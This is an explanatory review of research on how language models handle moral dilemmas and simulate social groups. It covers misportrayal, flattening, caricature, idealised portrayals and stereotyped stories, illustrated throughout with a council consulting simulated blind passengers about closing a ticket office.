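The definitions also apply to Ethan's story, though it comes from Kilov and colleagues' experiment. Suppose his two options are to obey his boss and say nothing, or to report the family to child protection services. As a compromise, he might give his boss two days to send someone trained to assess the children, and report the family himself if she doesn't. This keeps both the boss's wish to handle the matter internally and the aim of protecting the children, and the deadline is the rule that settles conflicts between them.

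A reframed alternative could start with the parents, who appear in the two original options only as people to report or leave alone. Their own clothes are old and ragged, so they may be poor rather than neglectful, and Ethan could ask what they need and help them contact a food bank. Or he could press the rescue to adopt a rule for any volunteer who sees a child in trouble. Both ideas go beyond the original choice, but both could fail these children if they are in danger at home, because a food parcel will not protect them and the new rule may come too late.

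In the dataset, people with graduate training wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, with the researchers filtering its suggestions. Fifteen models and 25 people then chose among the four options, which appeared in random order. Five people judged each dilemma. The table shows how often, in percent, they chose the added options:

| Who chose, and who wrote the alternatives | Compromise | Reframed | Either |
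|---|---|---|---|
| People, human-written | 34.8 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| People, GPT-5-written | 37.8 | 24.5 | 62.2 |
| Models, human-written | 25.9 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| Models, GPT-5-written | 52.1 | 29.9 | 82.0 |

Someone choosing at random would pick one of the two added options half the time. The models picked one less than half the time when people had written the added options, and far more often when GPT-5 had written them. All 15 models picked GPT-5's options more often than the human-written ones, by margins ranging from 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 for Qwen 3.5. GPT-5's margin was 45 points, close to the average of 41, so a preference for its own writing cannot be the main explanation.

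The two sets covered different dilemmas, so authorship may not have caused the difference. GPT-5's dilemmas may have been easier to escape, or its proposals more specific. But people chose the added options about equally often in both sets, which makes it harder to believe that GPT-5's were much better. The models may all favor a writing style that people don't particularly care about, and Choi and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They could test it fairly easily, since they also had GPT-5 write alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on. If style is the reason, a council should not ask a model to rank passengers' suggestions alongside another model's.

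How often the models chose the added options over the original ones also depended on the instructions. The main prompt told them to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. In a follow-up test with a neutral prompt, all 12 models chose the added options less often. The rate fell from 66.1% to 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 66.1% to 61.6% for GPT-5.

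Having more options also changed which values the models favoured. In the adviser dilemmas, they more often chose options that another model had classified under wisdom, and less often chose those classified under freedom and respect. For GPT-5, the share for freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points. A third option can look more prudent than the first two while giving less weight to a person's wish to decide for themselves.

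### How good the added options are

Choosing a good option from a list is easier than thinking of one. Choi and colleagues therefore had each of the 15 models write its own compromise and reframed alternative for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on. For a sample of these, 61 evaluators compared the human versions with those from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that each author won, and Qwen's overall results were close to Claude's:

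| Author | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3 | 33.3 | 23.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 59.3 |

GPT-5's reframed alternatives won two thirds of their comparisons overall but barely beat the human ones on feasibility. Claude's were less popular but more practical. The evaluators seem to have liked bold changes to a dilemma even when they doubted anyone could carry them out.

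Trained raters found a similar pattern when they scored the alternatives against checklists, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's reframed alternatives scored 90.0 for changing the structure of the dilemma, for example by introducing new stakeholders, while the human ones scored 60.0. The scores were closer for whether the action was possible within the scenario's legal, social and practical limits, with GPT-5 at 79.5 and people at 76.0. Claude scored highest on this item, at 86.5. Philosophy specialists also rated the alternatives against ethical checklists, and GPT-5 scored highest and people lowest.

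These results are good evidence that models can produce options outside a given pair, including some that readers prefer to those of educated people. They are weaker evidence that models notice who is missing. The reframing prompt told the model to introduce a principle, a way of deciding or a stakeholder's perspective absent from both options, so the model didn't have to recognize unprompted that something was missing. The checklist item also gives credit for several kinds of change, so a model can score high on it without bringing in anyone new.

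The human writers received similar instructions, as well as training with worked examples, so the models' instructions gave them no special advantage. But the writers had no firsthand knowledge of the situations, many of which came from films. Someone who uses the station every day might do much better than these writers on a question about it, particularly on feasibility. Nobody tried out the proposals. The raters judged short texts, and a proposal to put the clerk on the platform can read well even if the platform has no shelter and the clerk would refuse to work there.

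### Speaking as someone before proposing an option

A model might propose better options if it first spoke as the people affected. A simulated clerk might complain about standing outside in January, which would at least raise the question of shelter. Choi and colleagues, Kilov and colleagues, and *MOREBENCH* did not test this. In Choi and colleagues' procedure, the model wrote the alternative straight after reading the dilemma.

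A fair test would give a model the same dilemmas under several conditions. In one, it would propose an alternative directly. In another, it would first list the people affected and write a statement from each. In a third, it would write an equal amount of general reasoning, because extra thinking might help even without a role. Wilf and colleagues used a similar control when they tested SimToM. A fourth condition could supply the list of people, to show how much of any improvement came from noticing them and how much from writing their statements.

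Having the model speak as the clerk might expose a practical problem that a summary of the clerk's interests would miss. It might also lead the model to invent a grievance and design an option around it, and evaluators who had never met a station clerk could find that option very persuasive.

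## Whether simulated voices match the people they speak for

To test whether a simulated ticket clerk sounds like real ticket clerks, we have to ask real clerks and compare the answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, did this for social groups such as women, Black men and people with impaired vision. They also asked people outside each group to answer as if they were members, to check whether a model's answers were closer to those of the group or to outsiders' idea of it.

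They looked for two errors. Misportrayal means that a simulated member of a group sounds more like outsiders' imitations than like real members. Flattening means that simulated members differ less from one another than real members do. In a council, a misportrayed blind commuter could raise the concerns that sighted people expect, and a flattened group of blind commuters could all raise the same concern.

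### Insiders, outsiders and four models

The study covered 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as a member might, for a total of 3,200 people. In the summer of 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, a model whose developers had left moralizing replies out of its training data. They prompted each model to speak from the perspective of a given identity and collected 100 answers to each question.

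Everyone answered in free text, whereas most earlier comparisons used multiple choice. Free text shows what a person chooses to mention and why they hold a view, which matters for a simulation supposed to give a council new information.

The researchers used three kinds of question to test for misportrayal and flattening. One question was about the person's own life, such as "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" Two more were about political topics, chosen because survey data showed that the identities being compared differed most on them. For disability, these topics were immigration and climate change. The rest were annotation tasks, a kind of labelling work that companies pay people to do. Participants of different races judged whether messages were offensive, and participants of different genders rewrote complaints positively.

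### Measuring whom a simulated answer resembles

The main measure uses Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings a and b is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For each simulated answer, the researchers found the closest answer by a real member and the closest answer by an outsider. Suppose two blind passengers and two sighted imitators have commented on the ticket office plan, and a model has written three speeches as a blind passenger. The distances in this table are invented:

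| Simulated speech | Ruth, on the loudspeakers | Blind man, on the app | Imitator, on the app | Imitator, on the platform edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot find the buttons | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Afraid of falling on the track | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Misses the clerk's announcements | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The closest blind passengers are at distances of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20, which average 0.28. The closest imitators are at 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25, which average 0.20. On average, the model is therefore closer to the imitators, although its third speech is closest to Ruth's. With 100 speeches, a Welch's t-test would show whether the gap between the averages is bigger than chance would likely produce.

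Using the closest answer somewhat favors the model, because a speech about the app can count as close to blind passengers if just one of them fears the app. But embeddings also reflect tone and style, so a model's answers might be closer to the outsiders' answers partly because both are written in generalities. Wang and colleagues therefore also used five other measures. One averaged the embedding distances over all pairs of answers, two compared the words used, and two compared positions on a five-point scale. They also removed phrases such as "as a woman", which would have made some answers look alike for a trivial reason.

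### Who sounded like an outsider's imitation

Each identity had 24 comparisons on the question about its own life, one for each combination of four models and six measures. The simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people.

The two political questions doubled the number of comparisons to 48. Simulated answers were closer to the imitations in 32 of these for non-binary people and in 27 for people with impaired vision. The share fell for White people, to 15 of 48, and rose above half for members of Generation Z (27) and women (26). These results are weaker than those from the questions about people's own lives. The six measures also score the same answers, so 27 out of 48 is a rough indication of how consistent the pattern was, not 27 separate findings.

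The models did not misportray people on the annotation tasks. People gave much the same answers whatever their identity, and models did too whatever identity they were playing, so there was little for a model to get wrong. People with impaired vision did not do these tasks.

In one example of misportrayal, GPT-4 spoke as a person with impaired vision and said it might view immigration differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person would more likely discuss immigration itself than their eyesight. The councillor who shut her eyes made a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues compare misportrayal to research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to stand in for blind participants.

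The prompt gave blindness, low vision and colour blindness as examples of impaired vision, so some of the "insiders" may have known little more than the councillor about using a station without sight. The study is good evidence that models misportray this mixed group, but it doesn't measure how well they speak for people who have been blind from birth.

A simulation can sound like an outsider and still be right, since outsiders sometimes are. But Wang and colleagues object partly because of who gets to speak. Their example is autism, where relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and asked for medical treatment, while autistic people's own requests for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. A simulation that repeats the carers' view would add to that problem, even if each sentence in it were defensible.

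### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray people because web text rarely records who wrote it. A blind commuter who complains online about a late train has no reason to mention that she is blind, while a sighted columnist writing about accessibility may use the word "blind" in every paragraph. A prompt that asks for a blind commuter therefore makes the model more likely to write like the columnist. The commuter's own complaint has little influence because nothing in it shows that its writer is blind.

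This would also explain why the error affected such different groups. White Americans seldom mention their own race because they tend to treat it as the norm, so people who mention that someone is White are often not White themselves. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the training data.

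Research on risky decisions provides some support. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes a study in which models' choices were closer to what people expect others to do than to what people actually do. If people write down their expectations of others more often than their own choices, a model could learn those expectations even when no social group is involved.

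If labels such as "Black woman" lead a model to draw on outsiders' writing, names might work better, because names often appear next to text that their owners wrote. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight names, including Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. For Black men and Black women, named personas were often closer than labelled ones to real members of the group, with exceptions such as Black men simulated by Llama-2. Names helped less for White men and women.

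The prompts with names also differed in telling the model to speak "exactly like" the person. In a separate check, a similar change in wording clearly changed GPT-3.5's answers, so the names may not account for the whole effect. Names also can't signal some identities, such as being blind.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested five newer open models with personas identified by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". They also tried presenting the persona's identity as answers to an interviewer's questions. Both methods reduced the number of words that set a group's self-descriptions apart from those of White or male personas. But names did not bring survey answers closer to real people's in OLMo-2-7B, the model that did best on that test. Its average distance from the real answers was 0.14 with names in any format and 0.12 when the interview stated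 the identity outright, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Names can also mislead a model, as when one was given a surname common among Black Americans and described a history enthusiast from Paris.

### A hundred answers that sound like one person

To test for flattening, Wang and colleagues measured how much the 100 answers from each source differed from one another. They used the share of words and two-word phrases that were rare in the other answers, the average distance between embeddings, the total variance of the embeddings, and the number of points on the five-point scale that the answers covered. All four models gave less varied answers than real members on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five points in 100 attempts.

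In answers about being non-binary, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who "qualifies" as non-binary. A reader who saw only the simulated answers would not learn that non-binary people differ in their views on pronouns.

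Wang and colleagues blame the way training rewards models for producing the more likely text. This explanation needs some qualification, because the usual training loss favours the true mixture of answers over the most common one. The loss for each word is −log P(word), where P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that, at one point in their complaints, 60% of blind commuters write "platform" and 40% write "app". A model that gives those words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives "platform" 0.99 and "app" 0.01 has an average loss of 1.85, because it gave so little probability to the word that 40% of the commuters wrote. A program that samples from a well-trained model should therefore reproduce the true mixture.

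Post-training is a more likely cause of much of the flattening. Wang and colleagues suspect it is the cause in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the flattest of their models. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, a post-trained model, put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single survey answer 88% of the time. It was good at picking the majority opinion but gave almost no weight to any other. Neither study compared these models with their base versions, which would be the natural way to settle the question.

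### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, a setting that changes the probabilities before the program draws a word. If the model gives word i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program uses:

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. For example, if "app", "platform" and "cost" start at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 1.4 changes them to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15.

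Wang and colleagues tried GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4 it matched people on the share of rare words and phrases, but only because it had started to write nonsense. A higher temperature makes every unlikely word more likely, including words that make no sense in the sentence. GPT-4 still scored below people on the other three measures. Ruth's complaint about the loudspeakers has a different subject from a complaint about the app, and randomly changing the wording is a poor way to get from one to the other.

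Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found a similar result with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2. They showed people and models abstract art and inkblots and asked what objects, concepts and emotion came to mind. The models' answers were less varied than people's at all four temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.0.

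### Using identity to get variety

When testing a product, for instance, some designers use identity personas to get a wider range of ideas and don't need the answers to match any real group. Wang and colleagues worry that this essentialises identity by treating race or gender as a fixed trait that determines what people think. For example, when GPT-4 played a Black woman, it opened replies with "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", and as a White man it wrote "Hey buddy".

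The researchers tested whether identity labels were necessary for this purpose by comparing them with personality types, political leanings, star signs and short descriptions of invented people, such as someone with a cat called George. The tasks included replying to a friend who is moving to a new planet and listing the harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. For all four models, the widest range of answers could be produced without specifying race, gender, age or disability. The descriptions of invented people produced the widest range on three of the models, though partly because the models kept mentioning details such as the cat.

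If a council only wants a longer list of things that could go wrong with an app, it could ask a language model for the views of someone who is always late or someone who hates phones. That would add variety without attributing an invented opinion to blind people. But it wouldn't help the council learn what blind passengers think.

### Variety in newer models

The four models tested by Wang and colleagues are now obsolete. The researchers expected their results to last as long as companies trained models on web text in the usual way. So far, their finding about flattening has mostly held up.

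Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, had six recent models predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories based on each person's profile. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's real answers averaged 2.17, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5's and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Across all six models, the spread was 24% to 60% too small.

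Some of this shrinkage comes from the task. Two people with identical profiles may be very unequally happy, and the safest prediction for both is the average, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would vary less than people do. A model that plays a character is supposed to produce one of the people who might fit the description, so its answers should vary as much as people's do. Because Powdthavee's figures come from a prediction task, they are weaker evidence about role simulation than they first appear.

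All six models roughly reproduced the real pattern of variation, in which poorer people differ more from one another in life satisfaction than richer people do. When Powdthavee removed income from the profiles given to Claude, the pattern barely changed, so the model must have been able to infer it from the other details. A simulation that understates how much people differ can still be useful for showing where opinion is most divided.

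Free text gives more direct evidence. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, self-descriptions by simulated non-binary people were the least varied, and those by simulated men were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did comparatively badly. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B gave less varied descriptions than the much smaller OLMo-2-7B, so a larger model was not necessarily better. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (November 2026) also found that models compress the variety of people's preferences, this time about policy proposals, though it does not rule out using models in social research.

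Misportrayal is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of insiders, outsiders and models with a model from 2025 or 2026. The inkblot experiment comes closest. Zhao and colleagues asked people what they saw in the images, then asked others what, say, a Republican or a Democrat would see. The models answered first as a member of the group and then as someone predicting the group's answers. Another program tried to guess the group from the answers alone, a task on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

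The program guessed the group correctly from people's own interpretations 46% to 60% of the time, so the groups hardly differed. When people predicted what a group would see, it was right 57% to 79% of the time, because they exaggerated the differences. GPT-4o mini exaggerated them more, and the program's accuracy on its predictions reached 90% for political parties and 99.9% for introverts and extroverts in one set of results. These stereotypes did not match the real groups' answers, and they persisted after the researchers trained the models further on participants' responses.

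But when GPT-4o mini answered as a Republican or a Democrat, the program could barely tell their answers apart. Asking a model to speak as a blind passenger might therefore be better than asking it what blind passengers think. The evidence is weak, since people have few shared expectations about what Republicans see in an inkblot but many about blindness.

### Groups too far apart or too close together

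Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, present their results as the opposite of flattening. They gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic details of real survey respondents and measured how strongly group membership predicted the answers. Their measure, η² (eta squared), is the share of all variation that lies between groups:

η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

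Simulated people's attitudes seem to be far more predictable from their politics than real people's are. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the variation among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who used "flattening" to mean a loss of variety within a group. That loss raises η² even if the differences between groups stay the same. Suppose the variance among real people is 1 between groups and 9 within them, so that η² is 0.10. If a model shrinks both to 0.25, η² rises to 0.50. The groups' averages are then closer together than in reality, but group membership accounts for five times as large a share of the variance.

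The same arithmetic may explain why another study seems to find the opposite. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that, in its main test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the differences between societies less than half their real size. A model can underestimate the average difference between two countries and still make everyone within each country sound the same.

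Chen and colleagues also found that the models inflated gaps between groups two to four times. They measured these gaps by the share of each group's answers near the top of the scale. Flattening can affect this measure too, because when a group's answers bunch together, a small shift in their average can move nearly all of them past the cut-off.

Identity does not always have such a strong effect. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's error on survey questions by less than 2%, and did not reliably reduce it. Errors can also differ between models. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's simulated Republicans and Democrats fitted a stereotype of hostility towards the other party, while Gemini's fitted a stereotype of favouritism towards their own. A council that switched models might therefore get different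 complaints from its simulated passengers even if real passengers' views had not changed.

### Predicting one person

A model that predicts a group's answers correctly could still be wrong about Ruth. Chen and colleagues compared models' predictions for individuals with a lookup table, which gives each person the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the American survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model tied with it. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%. Demographic details don't predict any one person's answers well.

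Adding detail to a persona does not always help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. As the descriptions grew, the models' internal representations of the personas became more alike, and in one model the average distance between them fell from 14.38 to 5.90. In tests of how people respond to marketing, the simplest personas predicted behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with about 51% to 53% for detailed customer profiles.

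In the ticket office example, Ruth's longer description helped because it mentioned her screen reader, which is directly relevant to the app. A model can infer much less about what she would say from a phrase such as "cautious decision-maker". Voices built from interviews go beyond description by using what people have said.

Models do better at predicting averages. The economist Steve Bickley describes a *Nature* study, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had more mixed results. Some models got the direction of an effect right but not its size or how much it varied between groups.

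Chen and colleagues also matched whole populations much more closely when they asked the models what percentage of people would choose each answer, rather than asking for one person's answer. On the American survey, the gap between simulated and real distributions fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, where 0 means identical. A council could likewise ask a model what concerns blind passengers might have, and roughly how common each one is, before asking it to voice any of them. The list might include both the loudspeakers and the app, but the council could not learn from it which of them worries Ruth.

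## Exaggerated and idealised portrayals

Some simulated people are caricatures who bring every question back to their identity. Others are idealised and sound prouder and more contented than real members of the group. The terms "misportrayal" and "flattening" don't describe these traits, only ways in which a simulation fails to represent a real group.

### Two tests for a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that both sets a persona apart and exaggerates its defining traits. A simulated blind passenger can sound distinctive without being a caricature, since blind and sighted passengers may want different things from a station. She becomes a caricature when someone asks her about tickets and she talks mainly about blindness.

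The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic, and compared them with two sets of default texts. In one set, "a person" with no stated identity discussed the same topic. In the other, the same persona wrote with no assigned topic.

The first test, for individuation, checks whether the persona's texts differ from those of the unspecified person. The researchers converted both sets into embeddings, trained a classifier on 80% of them and used it to classify the rest. An accuracy near 50% means the persona made no detectable difference, so the texts cannot be caricatures and the testing stops.

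The second test, for exaggeration, places the persona's texts on a scale between the two defaults. The researchers first find the words that statistically separate the default sets. For a blind commuter and the closing of a ticket office, these might be "cane" and "independence" on one side and "queue" and "fares" on the other. Subtracting the average embedding of the topic words from that of the persona words gives a direction, V, which points from the topic towards the persona. The score is:

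(cos(S, V) − cos(D, V)) / (cos(P, V) − cos(D, V))

S stands for the texts under test, D for the unspecified person's texts on the topic and P for the persona's texts on no topic. Each cosine is an average over the set. A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as the unspecified person would, and a score of 1 means it sounds the same as when it has no topic.

In an invented example, the average cosine is −0.20 for anyone discussing the ticket office and 0.60 for a blind commuter with no topic. If the blind commuter's speeches about the office average 0.44, they score (0.44 + 0.20) / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.80 and are mostly about being blind. Speeches that kept to the loudspeakers and the clerk might average 0.04 and score 0.30.

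This calculation uses no real person's words. The "defining traits" come from GPT-4's portrayal of the persona, and a genuine complaint that involves a white cane could raise the score.

### The personas and topics that scored worst

Cheng and colleagues tested 14 identities on forum topics and on contentious survey questions posed in interviews. The classifier distinguished every identity from the unspecified person more often than chance, and its average accuracy in the interviews was above 95% for each identity. Because accuracy was so uniformly high, comparisons between personas depended on the exaggeration score.

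In the forum posts, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. In the interviews, the same personas scored highest, except that an 80-year-old replaced the Black persona. The male and female personas scored lowest.

Simulations exaggerated most on general, uncontroversial topics, especially health. On computers and electronics, the simulated non-binary person wrote about identity issues, while the one whose gender was unspecified kept to the topic. Making the health topic more specific lowered the exaggeration scores. A council would therefore do better to ask a simulated passenger how she copes with a late change of platform than for her views on public transport.

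A simulated persona can score low and still be a stereotype. GPT-4's simulated women scored low, but one of them, given no topic to write about, praised her new vacuum cleaner. The study included no personas with a disability, so it has no scores for people like Ruth.

Models newer than GPT-4 still produce exaggerated political personas. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) turned people's answers to a 2020 American election survey into short statements, such as "You are a strong Democrat", with lists of what the person loves and hates. They then had each persona rate both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 15 points wider than among the survey respondents. Every simulated Democrat and Republican called the other party's supporters hypocritical, selfish and mean. These results come from GPT-4o-mini, and those from three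 other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, were consistent with them.

Deleting the loves and hates from the descriptions reduced the gap to its real size. Deleting further political details made it smaller than the real gap, so a shorter description is not necessarily more accurate. Adding a love or hatred of soccer did not reduce the influence of the political details. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records people's positions but not how much they care about them, and that a model then treats every answer as an instruction.

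The word "blind" may work the same way. Ruth can go most of a morning without thinking about her blindness, but the word is in the prompt for every sentence the model writes.

### Cheerful posts and real ones

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, looked for the opposite problem, portrayals that are too flattering. They had three models write social media posts as someone with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Each prompt told the model to introduce itself and do one of six other things, such as describing its day or asking the community a question. Each model wrote 360 posts. For comparison, the researchers collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums by people who said they had these disabilities. Software then rated the sentiment of each post and looked for signs of depression:

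| Who wrote the posts | Negative overall | Moderate depression | Severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | none | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.3% to 3.6% | one post | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.6% | 4.2% | none |
| Reddit users | 53.1% | 26.3% | 20.4% |

Words for joy and trust were more common in the models' posts, and words for anger, disgust, fear and sadness were more common in the real ones. Among emotionally loaded words, "community", "inclusion", "journey" and "grateful" were typical of the models' posts, while "job", "pain", "doctor" and "money" were typical of the real ones.

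When GPT-4o-mini wrote as a blind user, its output described "a proud member of the blind community" who found other members inspiring. A real user, blind from birth, recalled hating every blind person at school and later realising that this was self-hatred.

Positive stereotyping means giving every member of a group the same flattering traits. One common form presents disabled people as existing mainly to inspire everyone else, which critics call "inspiration porn". Bombieri and colleagues found that the models' posts tended to move from a challenge through personal growth to acceptance, while many of the Reddit posts described exhaustion that had led to no growth.

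Reddit users are a poor sample of disabled people. Many people post because something has gone wrong, and "advice" and "vent" were among the words that distinguished the real posts from the models' posts. The depression forum also supplied 204 of the real posts. But the models wrote a sixth of their posts as people with depression, so the two collections have a similar mix. Even if the software flagged every post from the depression forum, it must also have flagged more than a third of the others. The sample also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o-mini showed no sign of depression in any of its 60 posts as a depressed person.

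A more serious problem is that the prompts told the models to introduce themselves. People tend to present themselves positively when they introduce themselves to strangers, and the Reddit users had not been told to do this. The models were also almost always positive when they wrote as "a person" with no stated disability, so much of the cheerfulness is unrelated to disability.

Mentioning a disability shifted the posts towards advocacy and strength and away from careers, festivals and dinner, though one prompt in six had asked for experiences related to the disability. Bombieri and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the idealisation by discouraging text that might offend, but they did not compare the models with their base versions.

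### The same identity on a questionnaire

Two of the same researchers, Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), had already found something close to the reverse in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*. They had four models fill in a 13-question survey as a US resident, 200 times for each description. With no further description, the resident was typically white, university-educated and in full-time work. Average life satisfaction ranged from 7.4 to 8.1 out of 10 across the models, compared with 5.96 in a survey of real people.

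Adding "You are a person with a disability" made the resident older, less educated and poorer, with shorter working hours and lower life satisfaction. Gemma 3's average fell to 4.3. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, so a difference between models cannot fully explain why their results differ.

Some of this deprivation is real, since disabled people have lower incomes on average, but the models gave too many of them the same profile. For example, they almost always made the disabled resident a woman, while census figures show roughly equal numbers of men and women.

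The two formats also require different information. A post can leave out the writer's income, which a questionnaire requires, and someone who is short of money may still write a cheerful introduction. A model may also draw on awareness campaigns when it writes a post and on reports about disadvantage when it fills in a form. Post-training could widen the gap, because a gloomy paragraph about disability looks offensive, unlike a ticked income band. Neither study tested these explanations.

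*Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked*, from Stanford HAI, describes research in which models tended to give socially desirable answers to personality surveys, so questionnaires do not generally make their answers negative. The resident with no further description also gave happier answers than real people do. The disability label therefore seems to have lowered the answers from a baseline that was too positive.

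In the posts, GPT-4o-mini also used more words for anger, fear and sadness and fewer for joy when it wrote as a disabled person than when it wrote as an unspecified person. The model may associate disability with hardship in both formats, but the posts may also contain enough pride and gratitude to hide this association.

The association is easier to see in a third format. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four students working on a group assignment, one of them autistic. They ran 120 simulations and questioned the characters after each conversation. The autistic students came across as struggling and in need of accommodation, and the others as responsible for providing it. Some questions encouraged this portrayal by asking whether autism had caused difficulties,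 but the non-autistic students rated autistic partners as harder to work with even when the question did not mention autism.

### Newer models and other languages

The models in these disability studies are all several generations old. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, most of them newer, in ten languages, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt fixed one fact about a character, such as their religion or housing, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model then wrote a story of about 200 words, making up the other details.

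Three small models, two of which had also written stories, then extracted the characters' details from about 650,000 stories. The researchers found 1,580 pairs of details that occurred together at least twice as often as chance would predict. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, and 12 made characters in business, finance or law Jewish unusually often. GPT-5.4 linked homelessness with disability unusually often. More capable models did no better, and by one measure did slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6 produced harmful associations despite scoring 99.7% on BBQ, a standard question-and-answer test of bias, so a good BBQ score is of little use for predicting what a model writes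 freely.

About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. They linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages they associate with developing countries. So a council that checked its simulated passengers in English would learn little about the ones it simulated in Hindi.

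These stories are in the third person, so they are indirect evidence about role simulation. The prompt also asked for many details of the character's background, which gives a model ample opportunity to use stereotypes. Harmful associations may still be accurate. The raters thought many of them were common in real life, including the one between homelessness and disability.

Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but asking them to be fair and objective made almost no difference. Having a model check its own stories would be less reliable, because the models underrated the harm in stereotypes about income, education and employment, which were among those they produced most often.

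### What each distortion does to a decision

Suppose the council asks a model for Ruth's view and gets an idealised one. In it, she says that losing the clerk will be a challenge, that she has overcome greater ones, and that she is grateful to the council for listening. The councillors now know what Ruth would lose, but they will probably underestimate how much it matters. They might keep the clerk if they knew that she would otherwise miss her train, but not if they thought she would grow from the experience.

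A caricature of Ruth would lead the councillors to address the wrong harm. If the simulated Ruth talked about inclusion and the dignity of blind people, the councillors, wanting to help, would pay for awareness training and braille signs. The clerk would still go, leaving nobody to tell Ruth when her train has moved to another platform.

The questionnaires' portrayal of Ruth as deprived could mislead them in another way. If they picture her as poor, divorced and unhappy, they may offer her cheaper fares or decide that she should not travel alone. They would overstate how badly off she is and still miss what she wants.

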